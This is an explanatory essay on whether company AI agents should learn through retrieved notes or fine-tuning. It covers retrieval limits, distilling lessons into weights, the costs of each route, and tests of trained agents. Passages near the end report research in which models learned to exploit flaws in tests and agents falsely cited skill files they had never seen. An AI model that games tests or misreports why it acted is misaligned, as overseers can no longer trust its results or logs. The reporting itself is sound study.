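Terminology is a weak reason to fine-tune, because general models have already been trained on most public jargon. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a Llama model with 8 billion weights to a version fine-tuned for medicine. The medical version did worse on two tests of jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms, though this is only one pair of models. Public text doesn't explain a company's private terms, but a glossary can provide their definitions.

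The search model may need to learn a field's vocabulary more than the model that writes the answer does. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured how many of the relevant passages appeared in the first ten results. A search model whose only extra training was on more text from the field found 25.6%. Training it to recognise when one text supports another raised this to 49.5%, and training it to tell relevant passages from similar-looking ones raised it to 73.2%. BM25, a standard keyword search that gives rare words more weight, found 67.8% without any training. So a company can train its search model or add keyword search without fine-tuning the model that writes the answers.

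Skill files can hold procedures, but a written rule doesn't always show how to apply it. *RAG+* (2025) stores worked examples with each piece of knowledge and retrieves both. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights scored 81% both without retrieval and with ordinary retrieval, and 85.6% when worked examples were added. The same model gained little from them on legal questions, where it already did well.

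To judge a case, an agent needs past cases and the ability to see which similarities matter. Retrieval can supply the cases, but the ability has to come from the model, so a company needs either a stronger model or training on many graded examples. Knowing what to look up is also hard, because the agent has to choose a search before it has read anything. An index of the collection helps, and training may help too.

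### Comparisons in code and medicine

Three studies tested a general model and a fine-tuned one, each with and without documents.

| Test | General model | General model with documents | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a line of private code (average of six models) | 24.8% | 53.8% | 44.2% | 57.4% |
| Medical exam questions (4 billion weights) | 46.4% | 47.3% | 53.3% | 51.4% |
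| Drawing conclusions from medical studies (27 billion weights, score out of 5) | 1.77 | 2.58 | 2.17 | 2.72 |

The code results come from *RAG or Fine-tuning?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which took 120,000 files from the Tencent department that runs WeChat and used them for both training and search. A model was given 20 lines from another file and had to predict the next line exactly. Training took hours on eight processors, while indexing the files for search with BM25 took two minutes, so the two methods did not use equal amounts of computing.

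Retrieval's score depended heavily on the search method. The 53.8% in the table is for BM25, which supplied the five most similar pieces of code. With CodeBERT, an older embedding model, the score was 24.2%, the same as with random code and slightly worse than with none. Fine-tuning beat three of the five search methods, but it lowered the average score on HumanEval, a general programming test, from 44.7% to 34.0%. Retrieval also kept improving for longer as files were added. In tests on three of the smaller models, going from 90,000 to 120,000 files added 2.3 points with BM25 and 0.35 with fine-tuning. The task probably favours retrieval, because a company's code often repeats itself and a model can copy a line it has just read.

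Fine-tuning helped more than retrieval on medical exam questions. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, compared Google's Gemma 3 with MedGemma, a version fine-tuned for medicine, on 1,273 MedQA questions. The models were the same size and used the same prompts and search system. MedGemma scored 6.8 points higher, a difference well beyond chance, while retrieval changed scores only slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance.

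But the two routes used different material. Google had trained MedGemma on medical data, while the search covered only explanations written for a different exam. The questions also mostly ask for a diagnosis or the next step in treatment, which a related passage rarely gives. *RAG+* also found that ordinary retrieval didn't help on MedQA.

The third test, *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026), uses 81 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. A model wrote the conclusion of each, and a panel of three other models scored it against the published conclusion. Without documents, the medically trained MedGemma scored 0.40 points higher than Gemma. When both could read the abstracts of the right studies, the lead shrank to 0.14. With abstracts found by a search, it was 0.31 or 0.15, depending on how many the search returned. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.2, so it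 is safer to conclude that documents helped both models a lot than that they made the medical training useless.

*ECG-LLM* (2025) found that retrieval and fine-tuning performed about equally on most measures for questions about electrocardiograms, but didn't test the two combined. Harrington and colleagues' share-price test had too few reports to show which worked better. Overall, the results favour retrieval when the documents contain the answer or something very like it, while fine-tuning helps more when the model must reason its way to an answer that isn't in them.

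### Specialised models against newer general ones

Newer general models may also outperform a fine-tuned one. According to OpenAI, Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, first tried retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning, and found that retrieval alone could answer only very simple legal questions. It then had OpenAI train a custom model on case law. In August 2024, Harvey reported that its own models beat the leading general ones on BigLaw Bench, its test of legal work. Harvey (2025) acknowledged that by May 2025, seven newer models running in its software did better than that original system. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) puts the rise in general models' scores at 60% to 90% since 2024.

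Harvey has since returned to training, this time with strong open models and a different aim. *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* describes reinforcement learning on long legal tasks, each graded against a list of criteria. The share of criteria that GLM-5.1 met rose from 85.3% to 91.3%, above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The share of tasks on which it met every criterion rose from 5.9% to 12.6%. Harvey attributed part of the gain to the model giving exact figures instead of rounding them (243 more criteria met), always producing the required file (185 more), and keeping to what the documents said (70 more). These are habits of careful work more than knowledge of law, and they are hard to look up. Harvey produced these results itself, on a benchmark it designed.

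In medicine, *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 benchmarks. Medical models generally beat the models they were built from, but general models ranked highest. On open-ended tasks, Baichuan M3, a medical model with 235 billion weights, won 56.8% of its comparisons, while a general Qwen3 model of the same size won 51.6% and GPT-5.2 won 63.9%. On tasks with checkable answers, Baichuan and Qwen3 performed about equally. MedGemma's strength is likewise its performance for its size, especially on medical images, according to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*.

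A specialised model built on an old base can do worse than a newer general model. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) asked models to find errors in financial documents and scored them with F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Dianjin-R1-7B, a finance model built on Qwen2.5, scored 15.8%, better than its base model but far below the 40.0% scored by Qwen3-8B, a newer general model. Specialised models compare better with general ones in narrower fields. *SteuerLLM* (2026) reports that a specialised model with 28 billion weights scored 28% on German tax-law exams, and that the only open model to score higher had 671 billion.

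Comparisons of finished medical products are more disputed. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that general models did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools that doctors use. The version published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 used newer models and added 100 real questions from doctors, with other doctors judging the answers blind. The general models did better again. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the companies' objections, including that general models may have been trained on the public test questions. A later study found that OpenEvidence did better, but the company helped collect the data and paid the doctors who judged the answers. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of fine-tuning, because the products differ in many other ways.

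MedMeta comes closest to testing whether specialised models still outperform general ones when both have good documents. Given the right abstracts, the specialised MedGemma scored 2.72, the same as Qwen3 8B, a general model less than a third of its size. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.16 with the abstracts and 2.90 without any documents. A company considering fine-tuning for knowledge should therefore first try a newer general model with the same documents.

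### Sets of documents that a search cannot return

Good documents help only if the search finds them. An embedding search usually represents each document as a single vector of *d* numbers and returns the *k* documents that best match the question's vector. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that the vector's length, *d*, limits which sets of documents the search can return together.

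Suppose there are *n* documents, and any *k* of them might be the right answer to some question. For each such set, there must be a question vector that scores every document in the set at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. (All vectors have length 1, and γ is a margin for safety.) Two different sets then need question vectors at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of vectors that far apart fit in *d* dimensions. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible sets, this gives

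C(*n*, *k*) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ, so *d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With a million documents and γ = 0.1, vectors need at least 52 numbers for sets of ten documents, 425 for sets of 100, and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Web-scale search mostly uses vectors of fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest in research have about 4,096. The theorem is therefore no obstacle to finding a handful of documents, but it could be when many documents match, as they might for "which of our contracts have this clause?"

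Real search models fail much earlier than this. In LIMIT, a test by Weller and colleagues, each of 50,000 short documents lists what an invented person likes. Each of 1,000 questions asks who likes a certain thing, and two documents answer it. The answers all come from the same 46 documents, which form 1,035 possible pairs, so almost every pair answers some question. The embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their first 100 results. When the collection contained only those 46 documents, the best model still got fewer than 60% of the correct ones into its first two results.

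The theorem alone can't explain failure on that scale. When the researchers adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, 12 numbers per document were enough for the small version of LIMIT, while the models they tested used 1,024 to 4,096. The way the models turn text into vectors must also contribute. Training the models on similar questions barely helped. LIMIT is an extreme case, since few companies need every possible pair of their documents, but it is still a good reason to test a search on questions that combine unrelated things, such as night-time releases that also changed customer data.

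### Different wording and too much text

BM25 came close to a perfect score on LIMIT because the right documents contain the same words as the question. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents of LIMIT's small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by 89% and a Qwen3 embedding model's fell by 39%. Keyword search and embeddings therefore have different weaknesses, and it makes sense to use both.

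Neither works well if the document contains the relevant fact but describes it in very different terms from the question. For example, a lawyer may want to find earlier deals in which the client gave in on an important point, but the files are unlikely to put it that way.

A search can compensate by returning more documents, but then the model has more to read. In MedMeta, returning ten abstracts per search instead of five raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 3.03 to 3.17 and lowered MedGemma's from 2.68 to 2.46. Both changes are within the margins of error, so they are only slight evidence that weaker models handle extra text less well. Medmarks offers some support for this, since large models scored about 0.87 on questions about long patient records and the smallest ones scored 0.57 to 0.70.

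CL-bench scores are also lower on longer inputs, though the longer documents may contain harder tasks. Harvey reports one case in which its agent, before training, opened a spreadsheet that put more than 200,000 characters into the context window, and its memo then discussed the wrong acquisitions.

### Agents that search more than once

If a question has several conditions, an agent can search for each one separately and keep the documents that appear in every list, so no single vector has to represent all the conditions. This wouldn't help with LIMIT, where each question has only one condition, but reading the documents would. Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 46 documents and 1,000 questions at once and answered every question correctly. With a larger collection, the agent can use search to get a rough list of candidates and then read those, provided the list includes the right documents.

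Repeated search also helps the agent find the right search terms. If its first results show that the company writes "change freeze" where the user wrote "no releases", it can search again with the company's term. To keep its input short, the agent can open single passages instead of whole files. Harvey's agent did this more often after training. In one task, it made 24 calls to read files instead of 44 and took in about half as much text from its tools.

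An agent can also give parts of a collection to sub-agents, which read them in their own context windows and report back. Harvey tried this on reviews of companies for sale, where one task can involve 80 million tokens of documents. The best ordinary agent met 43.8% of the criteria. GLM-5.2 with sub-agents met 46.1%, and training raised this to 60.1%, largely because the model learned to give the sub-agents more of the reading.

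Agents are still poor at knowing when they have searched enough. In *LAB*, Pereyra and Grupen (2026) created a fictional law firm with 266 past matters, 9,288 files and 108 million tokens of text. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 took five minutes or more per task and met only about half of the criteria. They mostly reasoned correctly about what they found, but stopped before they had found everything. Neither model gave a complete answer on any of the tasks that required the longest lists.

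Harvey had a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, study the firm's files in advance, write a million tokens of structured notes and train on the contents. Harvey reports that the model then met over 15% more criteria and used 58% fewer tokens. It gives only the combined result, so the notes alone might account for most of the improvement.

### Telling search errors from missing ability

To tell whether wrong answers come from search, from reading or from missing ability, a company can collect some failures for which a specialist knows the right answer and the documents that support it. It can then work through them in this order, running each test several times because a model's answers vary:

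1. **Check the documents and the marking.** When Ha and colleagues reversed the claims in the abstracts, every model's score fell to about 1 out of 5, because the models built their conclusions on the false claims. Warner and colleagues found that their first marking program rejected correct answers with unexpected formatting. Neither problem calls for a different model.
2. **Give the model the right documents directly.** If it now succeeds, the error came from search. The agent's log shows whether the document was missing from the store, ranked too low, or came up and went unread.
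3. **Give it only the relevant passages, with a list of what the answer must contain.** If this works, the model had trouble reading. Shorter extracts, a checklist or sub-agents may be enough.
4. **Add a worked example, then try a stronger general model.** If the example helps, it belongs in the store. If only the stronger model succeeds, the company can compare the price of switching with the price of training.
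5. **Treat what remains as missing ability.** Fine-tuning is worth trying if there are enough similar cases to train on and others to test with.

On MedMeta, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.17 with the abstracts its search found and 3.16 with exactly the right ones, so better search would not raise its score. Gemma scored at most 2.37 with searched abstracts and 2.58 with the right ones. Better search could add about 0.2 points, which would still leave Gemma 2.4 points short of full marks. Some of that gap may be impossible to close, since the original researchers had the full studies and the models had only abstracts. The rest could come from trouble with reading or from missing ability, and steps 3 and 4 would distinguish the two. Even if ability is missing, the model would need the right kind of training, and MedGemma's medical training added only 0.14 points.

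Sometimes an agent answers correctly when it has the right documents but stops searching before it finds them. The company can first give it an index and tell it to check every relevant file. If it still stops too early, training it to search may be justified.

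## Training stored lessons into the weights later

An agent can first store a lesson as a text note, which takes effect at once and which people can correct. The company can later train the notes that prove useful into the weights. Researchers call this consolidation, by analogy with the fast and slow memory stores that McClelland and colleagues proposed for the brain. If it works, the agent can apply a lesson without first finding and reading the note.

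### From a note to a habit

In the payments example, the company would go through these steps:

1. The agent writes lessons from its attempts and uses them as ordinary notes.
2. The company runs new tasks with and without the lessons, and keeps the ones that help.
3. The agent attempts many practice releases with those lessons in its context window.
4. A program discards the failed attempts and cuts the lessons out of the rest.
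5. Training makes the model more likely to act the same way when it sees only the task.

The model with the lessons is the teacher, and the model without them is the student. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) calls this version off-policy because the student learns from text the teacher wrote. In the on-policy version, such as SDFT, the student writes the attempts itself.

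Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, tested the whole sequence, from writing lessons to training on them, on mathematics and two text games. Small Qwen models wrote lessons from their own attempts without seeing correct answers. The researchers built up 300 collections of lessons, tried each on fresh problems, and trained on the best.

| Task | No lessons | Lessons in context | Off-policy training | On-policy training |
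|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (8 billion weights) | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| Frozen Lake, crossing a grid with holes (1.7 billion) | 6.3% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Sokoban, pushing a box to a target (4 billion) | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |

The trained models did slightly better than the same models reading the lessons, which could take up 16,384 tokens in mathematics. Reading the lessons already gave most of the improvement. On Frozen Lake, choosing the best collection of lessons in step 2 added about 11 points, and training added about 7. With randomly chosen collections, the model scored 20.2% when it read the lessons and 26.5% after on-policy training. On a separate test of following instructions, scores fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points after on-policy training on the best lessons and by 0.5 to 1.9 points after off-policy training.

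### How much the lessons add to ordinary fine-tuning

A model can also improve by training on its own successes, without lessons. *Fine-Tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills* (Ibrahim, Rozanov and Rei, 2025) compared this with training lessons into the weights. The researchers ran agents on 1,200 household tasks in ALFWorld and 1,200 purchases in WebShop, a simulated online shop. GPT-4o read each failed attempt and wrote one to four short hints, such as a reminder to open a container before putting something in it. The agents then repeated each task with three relevant hints, retrieved once at the start. The researchers kept the successful attempts, removed the hints from them and trained a LoRA adapter on the resulting text.

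| Agent with 14 billion weights | Household tasks completed | Tokens per task | Shopping score (out of 100) | Tokens per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.9% | 50,130 | 60.9 | 7,990 |
| Untrained, with hints | 82.1% | 53,970 | 67.1 | 11,050 |
| Trained on successes without hints | 85.5% | 50,360 | 72.1 | 4,290 |
| Trained on successes with hints, then tested without them | 91.0% | 44,820 | 72.4 | 4,270 |

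On the household tasks, the student did best and used 17% fewer tokens than the agent that read hints. In the shop, it used 61% fewer tokens, but plain fine-tuning did almost exactly as well, so the hints contributed very little there. The household result is uncertain because the student beat plain fine-tuning by only seven or eight tasks out of 134, and the researchers trained each agent only once.

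In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) offer stronger evidence that written guidance improves the training material. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on 773 successful ALFWorld attempts made without a skill file, and it completed 54.7% of the test tasks. After training on the same number of attempts made with a skill file, which they then removed, it completed 82.5%. But the same model reached 92.0% through GRPO alone, with no skill file. Practice may therefore improve a model more than written lessons do where a simulator can score attempts. The best result, 96.4%, came from training on the guided attempts first and then using GRPO.

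Training can also help a small model benefit from lessons that hurt its performance when it reads them. In Ibrahim and colleagues' shop, hints lowered a 7-billion-parameter agent's score from 28.1 to 18.5, but the student trained on attempts made with hints scored 61.0, compared with 54.4 for plain fine-tuning. The student probably benefited because it was trained only on attempts that scored at least 67, which excluded those the hints had spoiled. Ye and colleagues also found that lessons from a larger model made smaller models worse when they read the lessons but better when they learned them through distillation.

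### Putting the procedure in the weights and progress in the prompt

Some of what an agent needs to know changes too often to train into its weights. The order of steps in a release may stay the same for years, while the state of today's release changes every minute. *From History to State* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the procedure from the state with a method called constant-context skill learning. Each family of tasks has its own LoRA adapter, which stores the procedure. Before each action, the agent reads the task, the latest observation, its previous step and a short "state block". In WebShop, the block lists the current search, the product on screen, the options already chosen and the ones still missing. An ordinary program updates the block by fixed rules.

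They trained the adapters to imitate expert attempts, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for completing each subgoal. The table compares the results for Qwen3-8B with those of an untrained agent that rereads its whole history before every action.

| | New household tasks | Shopping | New science experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the trained agent | 89.6% | 76.8% | 66.4% |
| Prompt tokens per action, untrained with full history | 1,320 | 3,093 | 1,938 |
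| Prompt tokens per action, trained with state block | 180 | 488 | 496 |
| Total tokens per task, untrained with full history | 34,145 | 46,531 | 39,550 |
| Total tokens per task, trained with state block | 2,851 | 3,353 | 16,182 |

The untrained agent completed only 46.3% of the household tasks and 3.8% of the purchases, so it is a weak baseline. A short playbook in the prompt might have saved many of the same tokens, but the study didn't include one. The adapters also learned from expert attempts, whereas in the other studies the agent started from written lessons.

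The readable part of the system still contributed a good deal to the agent's success. In the shop, adding the state block raised the untrained model's success rate from 5.6% to 23.6%. Imitation then raised it to 62.2%, and reinforcement learning to 76.8%. An agent trained without the block reached only 61.2%. Designing the block takes effort because someone has to decide what the program should track for each family of tasks. With a block written by GPT-5.4, the success rate was 65.8%.

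This suggests training the release agent to test changes before releasing them, and leaving the approver's name in the prompt. *SkillCore* (2026) similarly puts general procedures in the weights and keeps task-specific skill files available when the agent runs.

A supervisor can read the state block during a task, and the company can detach an adapter without affecting other skills. But part of the token savings comes from leaving out the agent's reasoning. The trained household agent writes about 7 tokens per action, compared with about 50 for the untrained one, because its training examples contained only actions. If an agent trained this way skips an approval, the log shows the skipped step but not the reason.

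### Google's sleep framework

Consolidation can also start from information already in a model's network instead of from text. On 27 October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented a model that moves recent information from one part of its network to another. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The network has blocks that change at different speeds. While the model is "awake", it takes in new information, which the fast blocks hold for a while. While it is "asleep", it receives no outside input and goes through two stages.

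The first stage is memory consolidation. Before the model overwrites a fast block, it activates a small set of unused weights in a slower one. The original model is the teacher, and the student is the model with the overwritten fast block and the new weights. Training adjusts only the new weights until the student behaves like the teacher. The older weights in the slow block stay fixed, so the new information doesn't overwrite what they hold.

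In the second stage, called "dreaming", the model writes practice texts about what it has learned. The method selects the most promising texts and a few random ones, then trains a separate copy of the model on each. It rewards the model for texts that improve the copy's performance.

In one test, the model had to answer 974 questions about 200 passages without seeing the passages again. The untrained model got 31.9% right, and plain fine-tuning barely changed this (32.0%). The full method got 46.2% right, but only 36.2% without dreaming, so most of the gain came from the practice texts. SEAL, an earlier method that also writes its own practice texts, scored 43.2%. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues' models learned more from documents after another model had written out their implications. None of the models in the 974-question test could look up a passage, so it doesn't show whether sleep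 works better than retrieval.

Sleep helped more clearly when the model learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. The model lost most of its gains with in-context learning alone, but with three stages of consolidation it did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. The gains in mathematics were smaller. Qwen3-8B rose from 73.8% to 79.2% on AIME 2024 and from 68.1% to 69.0% on AIME 2025, while GRPO reached 76.4% and 68.1%. The model also solved 80% of the ARC puzzles it was tested on, but there were only eight, chosen from puzzles known to be solvable.

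Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out that people still set the training rules, so the model isn't redesigning itself. It also warns that if Google ships this design, a model's knowledge could change on a schedule outsiders can't see. There would be no written note to check before a change, because the short-term memory isn't text. Developers could log and read the dreams, but these are practice material, not a list of what the model has learned.

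### Fast changes in text and slow changes in weights

*Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that long-lived agents need both retrieval and fine-tuning. Its proposed agent has a core model, a working memory for the current task and a long-term memory that persists between tasks. While working, the agent learns by storing and retrieving memories. Once it has gathered a lot of experience, it replays these memories during quiet periods and trains the core model on them. This training is meant to improve the model's general abilities, so facts and individual events can stay in long-term memory.

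Dorovatas and colleagues reject two simpler designs, storing lessons only as text and training the model constantly. A text store keeps growing, long inputs cost more to process and lower accuracy, and a frozen model can't adapt if its work changes fundamentally. Constant training makes the model forget, and each update needs careful tuning. Rare updates reduce these risks but, as the researchers acknowledge, don't remove them.

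The paper presents no experiments. Its argument against storing lessons only as text is weaker for a company than for an agent that must run for decades on one model. A company that switches to a newer model every few months already gets slow weight updates from the developer. Those updates don't include the company's own lessons, but it can carry them over as text.

Consolidation also has to work more than once. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026) found that on-policy distillation works well for one round, but performance degrades when it is repeated. This is possibly because each trained model becomes the next teacher, and a model trained to work without notes may get worse at using them. *ReSAIL* (2026) therefore also trains the model to keep its ability to use notes, and reports continued gains over three rounds in two text environments.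 Another option is to return to the original weights each time and train on the whole record. This takes longer as the record grows, but every version is only one training run away from the model the company first tested.

### What a kept note guarantees

The company has good reasons to keep its notes after training. The notes record what it meant to teach, when, and on what evidence. People can still find mistakes in them, and the company can use them to train a different model.

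In Anthropic's text-only version of "dreaming", Claude reviews its notes between sessions and can correct mistakes in them. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes a run of the video game Pokémon Red in which Claude had noted that a building stood on the east side of a mountain, when it stood on the west. Claude therefore thought it had already crossed the mountain, fell off the same ledge three times and walked back to the previous town. During dreaming, it compared the note with the word-for-word log and corrected the note, and on the next attempt it crossed the mountain. If Anthropic had already trained the wrong note into the weights, correcting the text might not have fixed the mistake.

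This is because training works on the attempts, and the note only influenced how the agent made them. The student may learn less than the note contains, apply it too widely or pick up something else from the attempts. Liu, He and colleagues found the last problem when they removed the skill file and trained agents on the full attempts. The agents still referred to the missing file in 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs. One wrote, "According to the skills, I should first locate the desklamp", with no skills in its context. When the researchers trained only an adapter, the figure reached 79.8% in one setting.

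A supervisor who reads such a line may look for a file that the agent never saw, or find one that has changed since training. Telling the teacher not to mention the file made the problem worse, and later reinforcement learning left most of the false references in place because they don't affect the reward. Finding the sentences that mentioned the file and excluding them from training worked much better. In WebShop, this cut false references from 46.0% of runs to 3.4% without lowering success. *Towards Effective Experiential Learning* (2026) has the model rewrite such attempts instead. Both methods make the log more accurate, but it no longer shows which lesson led to a decision.

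Training on attempts can also pass on a tendency that no check of their results would catch. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers deliberately prompted a model to exploit flaws in tests, deleted every answer that did so, and trained the model on the remaining answers without the prompt. It then exploited tests more often than before. About half of the reasoning passages in the training examples mentioned a test case, although most looked innocent. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports the opposite effect when researchers generated answers with a prompt that discouraged misbehaviour and trained on them with one that permitted it. A company should therefore keep the attempts as well as the notes, and read a sample of the reasoning before training on it.

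After training, deleting a note no longer removes the lesson. If the company abolishes the approval rule and deletes its note, the agent may keep asking the on-call engineer for approval. Unless the lesson has its own adapter, the company has to retrain the agent without it, which requires the remaining notes, the practice attempts and the original weights. Some designs would not keep all of this material. *SIRI* (2026) discards its skill collection after training, and Dorovatas and colleagues suggest that an agent could compress or eventually delete memories once the model has absorbed them. This makes the store smaller but removes the record of what the company taught the agent.

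### Testing the trained agent against its notes

To check whether the trained behaviour matches the note, the company can give the same cases to three agents: the original model without the note, the original model with it, and the trained model without it. The cases should go well beyond those used in training.

| Case | What a bad result would mean |
|---|---|
| An ordinary payments release | The agent didn't learn the lesson |
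| The same request in different words | It learned the wording of the practice tasks |
| A spelling correction on the payments page | It applies the lesson too widely |
| A release with a new note that names a different approver | The old habit overrides current instructions |
| A release after the company has abolished the rule and told the agent so | The lesson has outlived its note |
| Unrelated work, such as answering a customer | Training damaged other abilities |

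Even an agent that does well is worth testing on reworded instructions. When Xie and colleagues paraphrased the shopping instructions, their trained agent's success rate fell from 76.8% to 72.2%. The case with a new approver matters most for safety, because Liu, He and colleagues warn that a model that recalls rules missing from its prompt may keep following them when the prompt gives different instructions.

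Inhar (2026), in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, defines interference as the expected divergence between an agent's behaviour before and after an update. The same idea gives two useful measures here. Let *p*₀ be the original model, *p*₁ the trained one, *c* the note and *x* a case, and let *D* measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

lesson gap = average of *D*( *p*₁(· | *x*), *p*₀(· | *x*, *c*) ) over cases the note covers

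side effect = average of *D*( *p*₁(· | *x*), *p*₀(· | *x*) ) over cases it doesn't cover

Both should be small. A company that can't see the model's probabilities can count decisions instead. If the original model with the note waits for approval in 96 of 100 payment releases and the trained model does so in 94, the lesson seems to have carried over. But if the original model asks for approval for 1 of 100 spelling corrections and the trained model asks for 22, the training has also taught it to ask for approval where nobody wrote a rule requiring it.

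Small tests can miss rare failures. If an agent makes no mistakes in 50 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. For a step that must never fail, the company still needs the hook that blocks an unapproved release. It also has to repeat the tests after every round of training, because each round produces a new model. Chan notes in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single model that doesn't change.

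## Comparing the costs, and what companies have chosen

A company has to test the agent after each round of training, and it pays for both the training and the tests before the tuned agent does any work. A text store costs much less to set up, but the company pays for the model to reread the notes at every step. Which option is cheaper depends mostly on how much work the agent does before the company replaces its model.

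### What each route charges for

With text, the main running cost is context, because providers charge for every token a model reads. The harness resends the agent's instructions and notes with each call (each request to the model for the next action), so it sends the same notes 25 times during a release that takes 25 actions. The cost therefore depends less on the size of the store than on how much of it goes into each call. *Cross-Platform Agent Portability* (Vaughan, 2026) estimates that a skill's name and description take about 100 tokens, and recommends at most 5,000 for its instructions. An agent with 50 skills installed and one of them open would therefore read up to about 10,000 tokens of skills per call.

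Search can cost extra. OpenAI charges $2.50 per 1,000 calls to its hosted file search, plus $0.10 a day for each gigabyte of storage after the first. Searching and reading the results also delay the answer.

Notes also need upkeep, which is easy to leave out of a budget because no provider bills for it. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a test in which facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent that only added notes scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. So a company that doesn't pay someone to retire old notes, or to maintain a program that does, may be better off without notes.

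Fine-tuning moves most of the cost to the start. The training run can be cheap. OpenAI lists a price of $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1, so 1,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each, used three times, would cost $150. Checking those examples takes far longer and, at five minutes each and $50 an hour, would cost about $4,200.

The company then has to test the tuned model. Couch (2026), in *You probably don’t want to fine-tune*, points out that a model tuned to classify insurance claims still relies on many abilities that nobody thought to train, and warns that the model is more likely to lose them if all its weights are trained than if only an adapter is. The company also has to host the tuned model, either with a provider that may charge more per token or on a rented server that costs the same when it is idle.

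Finally, the company may have to repeat much of this when a better base model comes out. Datawizz (2026), which sells a system for continual training, says the next round often starts the whole process again. It recommends keeping users' corrections and the outcomes of past tasks in a form that can train the next model. The company then doesn't have to collect the data twice, but it still has to train and test again.

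### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Suppose a tuned model no longer needs some of the text that the untuned model has to read, as in several of the distillation experiments. Let *T* be the number of context tokens saved per call, *p* the price per token, *q* the extra cost per call of using the tuned model, *F* the full cost of tuning, and *N* the number of calls before the company replaces the base model. Fine-tuning pays if

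*N*(*Tp* − *q*) > *F*

The part in brackets is the net saving per call. If it is zero or negative, tuning never pays for itself through shorter prompts, however many calls the agent handles.

If *T* = 20,000, *p* = $0.30 per million tokens, *q* = $0.001 and *F* = $5,000, reading the text costs $0.006 per call. Subtracting *q* leaves a net saving of $0.005 per call, so the company breaks even after one million calls. If it replaces its model every six months, it needs about 5,500 calls a day to break even. At 25 calls per release, the payments agent would have to make about 220 releases a day.

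The $5,000 is modest, since the examples above would use up most of it before any testing. At *F* = $50,000, the company would need ten million calls.

### Current prices and the effect of caching

The assumed price of $0.30 doesn't match the standard input price of any model below. It is well under the price of the strongest models and three times that of the cheapest. But providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. With prompt caching, a provider saves the activations a model computed for the opening part of a prompt and reuses them if the next prompt starts with exactly the same text.

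The table uses late-2026 prices from OpenAI for the two GPT-6.2 models and for Terra and Luna, and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The other assumptions are the same, and the table excludes the charge for putting text into the cache.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Calls to break even | Cached price per million tokens | Calls to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | 31,000 | $0.40 | 714,000 |
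| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | 31,000 | $0.20 | 1.7 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | 128,000 | $0.10 | 5 million |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | 263,000 | $0.05 | Never |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | 5 million | $0.01 | Never |

Without caching, a company that uses one of the most expensive models could recover $5,000 within weeks. With caching, it needs 23 times as many calls on Astra and 53 times as many on Fable to recover the same amount. On the two cheapest models, the cached text costs no more than the assumed extra charge for a tuned model, so fine-tuning saves no money.

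Real costs fall between the two columns, because someone has to pay to fill the cache. For GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens to store text for 30 minutes and $0.10 to read it back. If *k* calls share one stored copy, the average price is

*p* = (2.50 + (*k* − 1) × 0.10) / *k*

With 12 calls, this comes to exactly $0.30, so the original assumption fits a mid-priced model in moderately busy use. With 100 calls it falls to about $0.12, and the break-even point rises to 3.4 million. With a single call, caching costs more than sending the text at the normal price.

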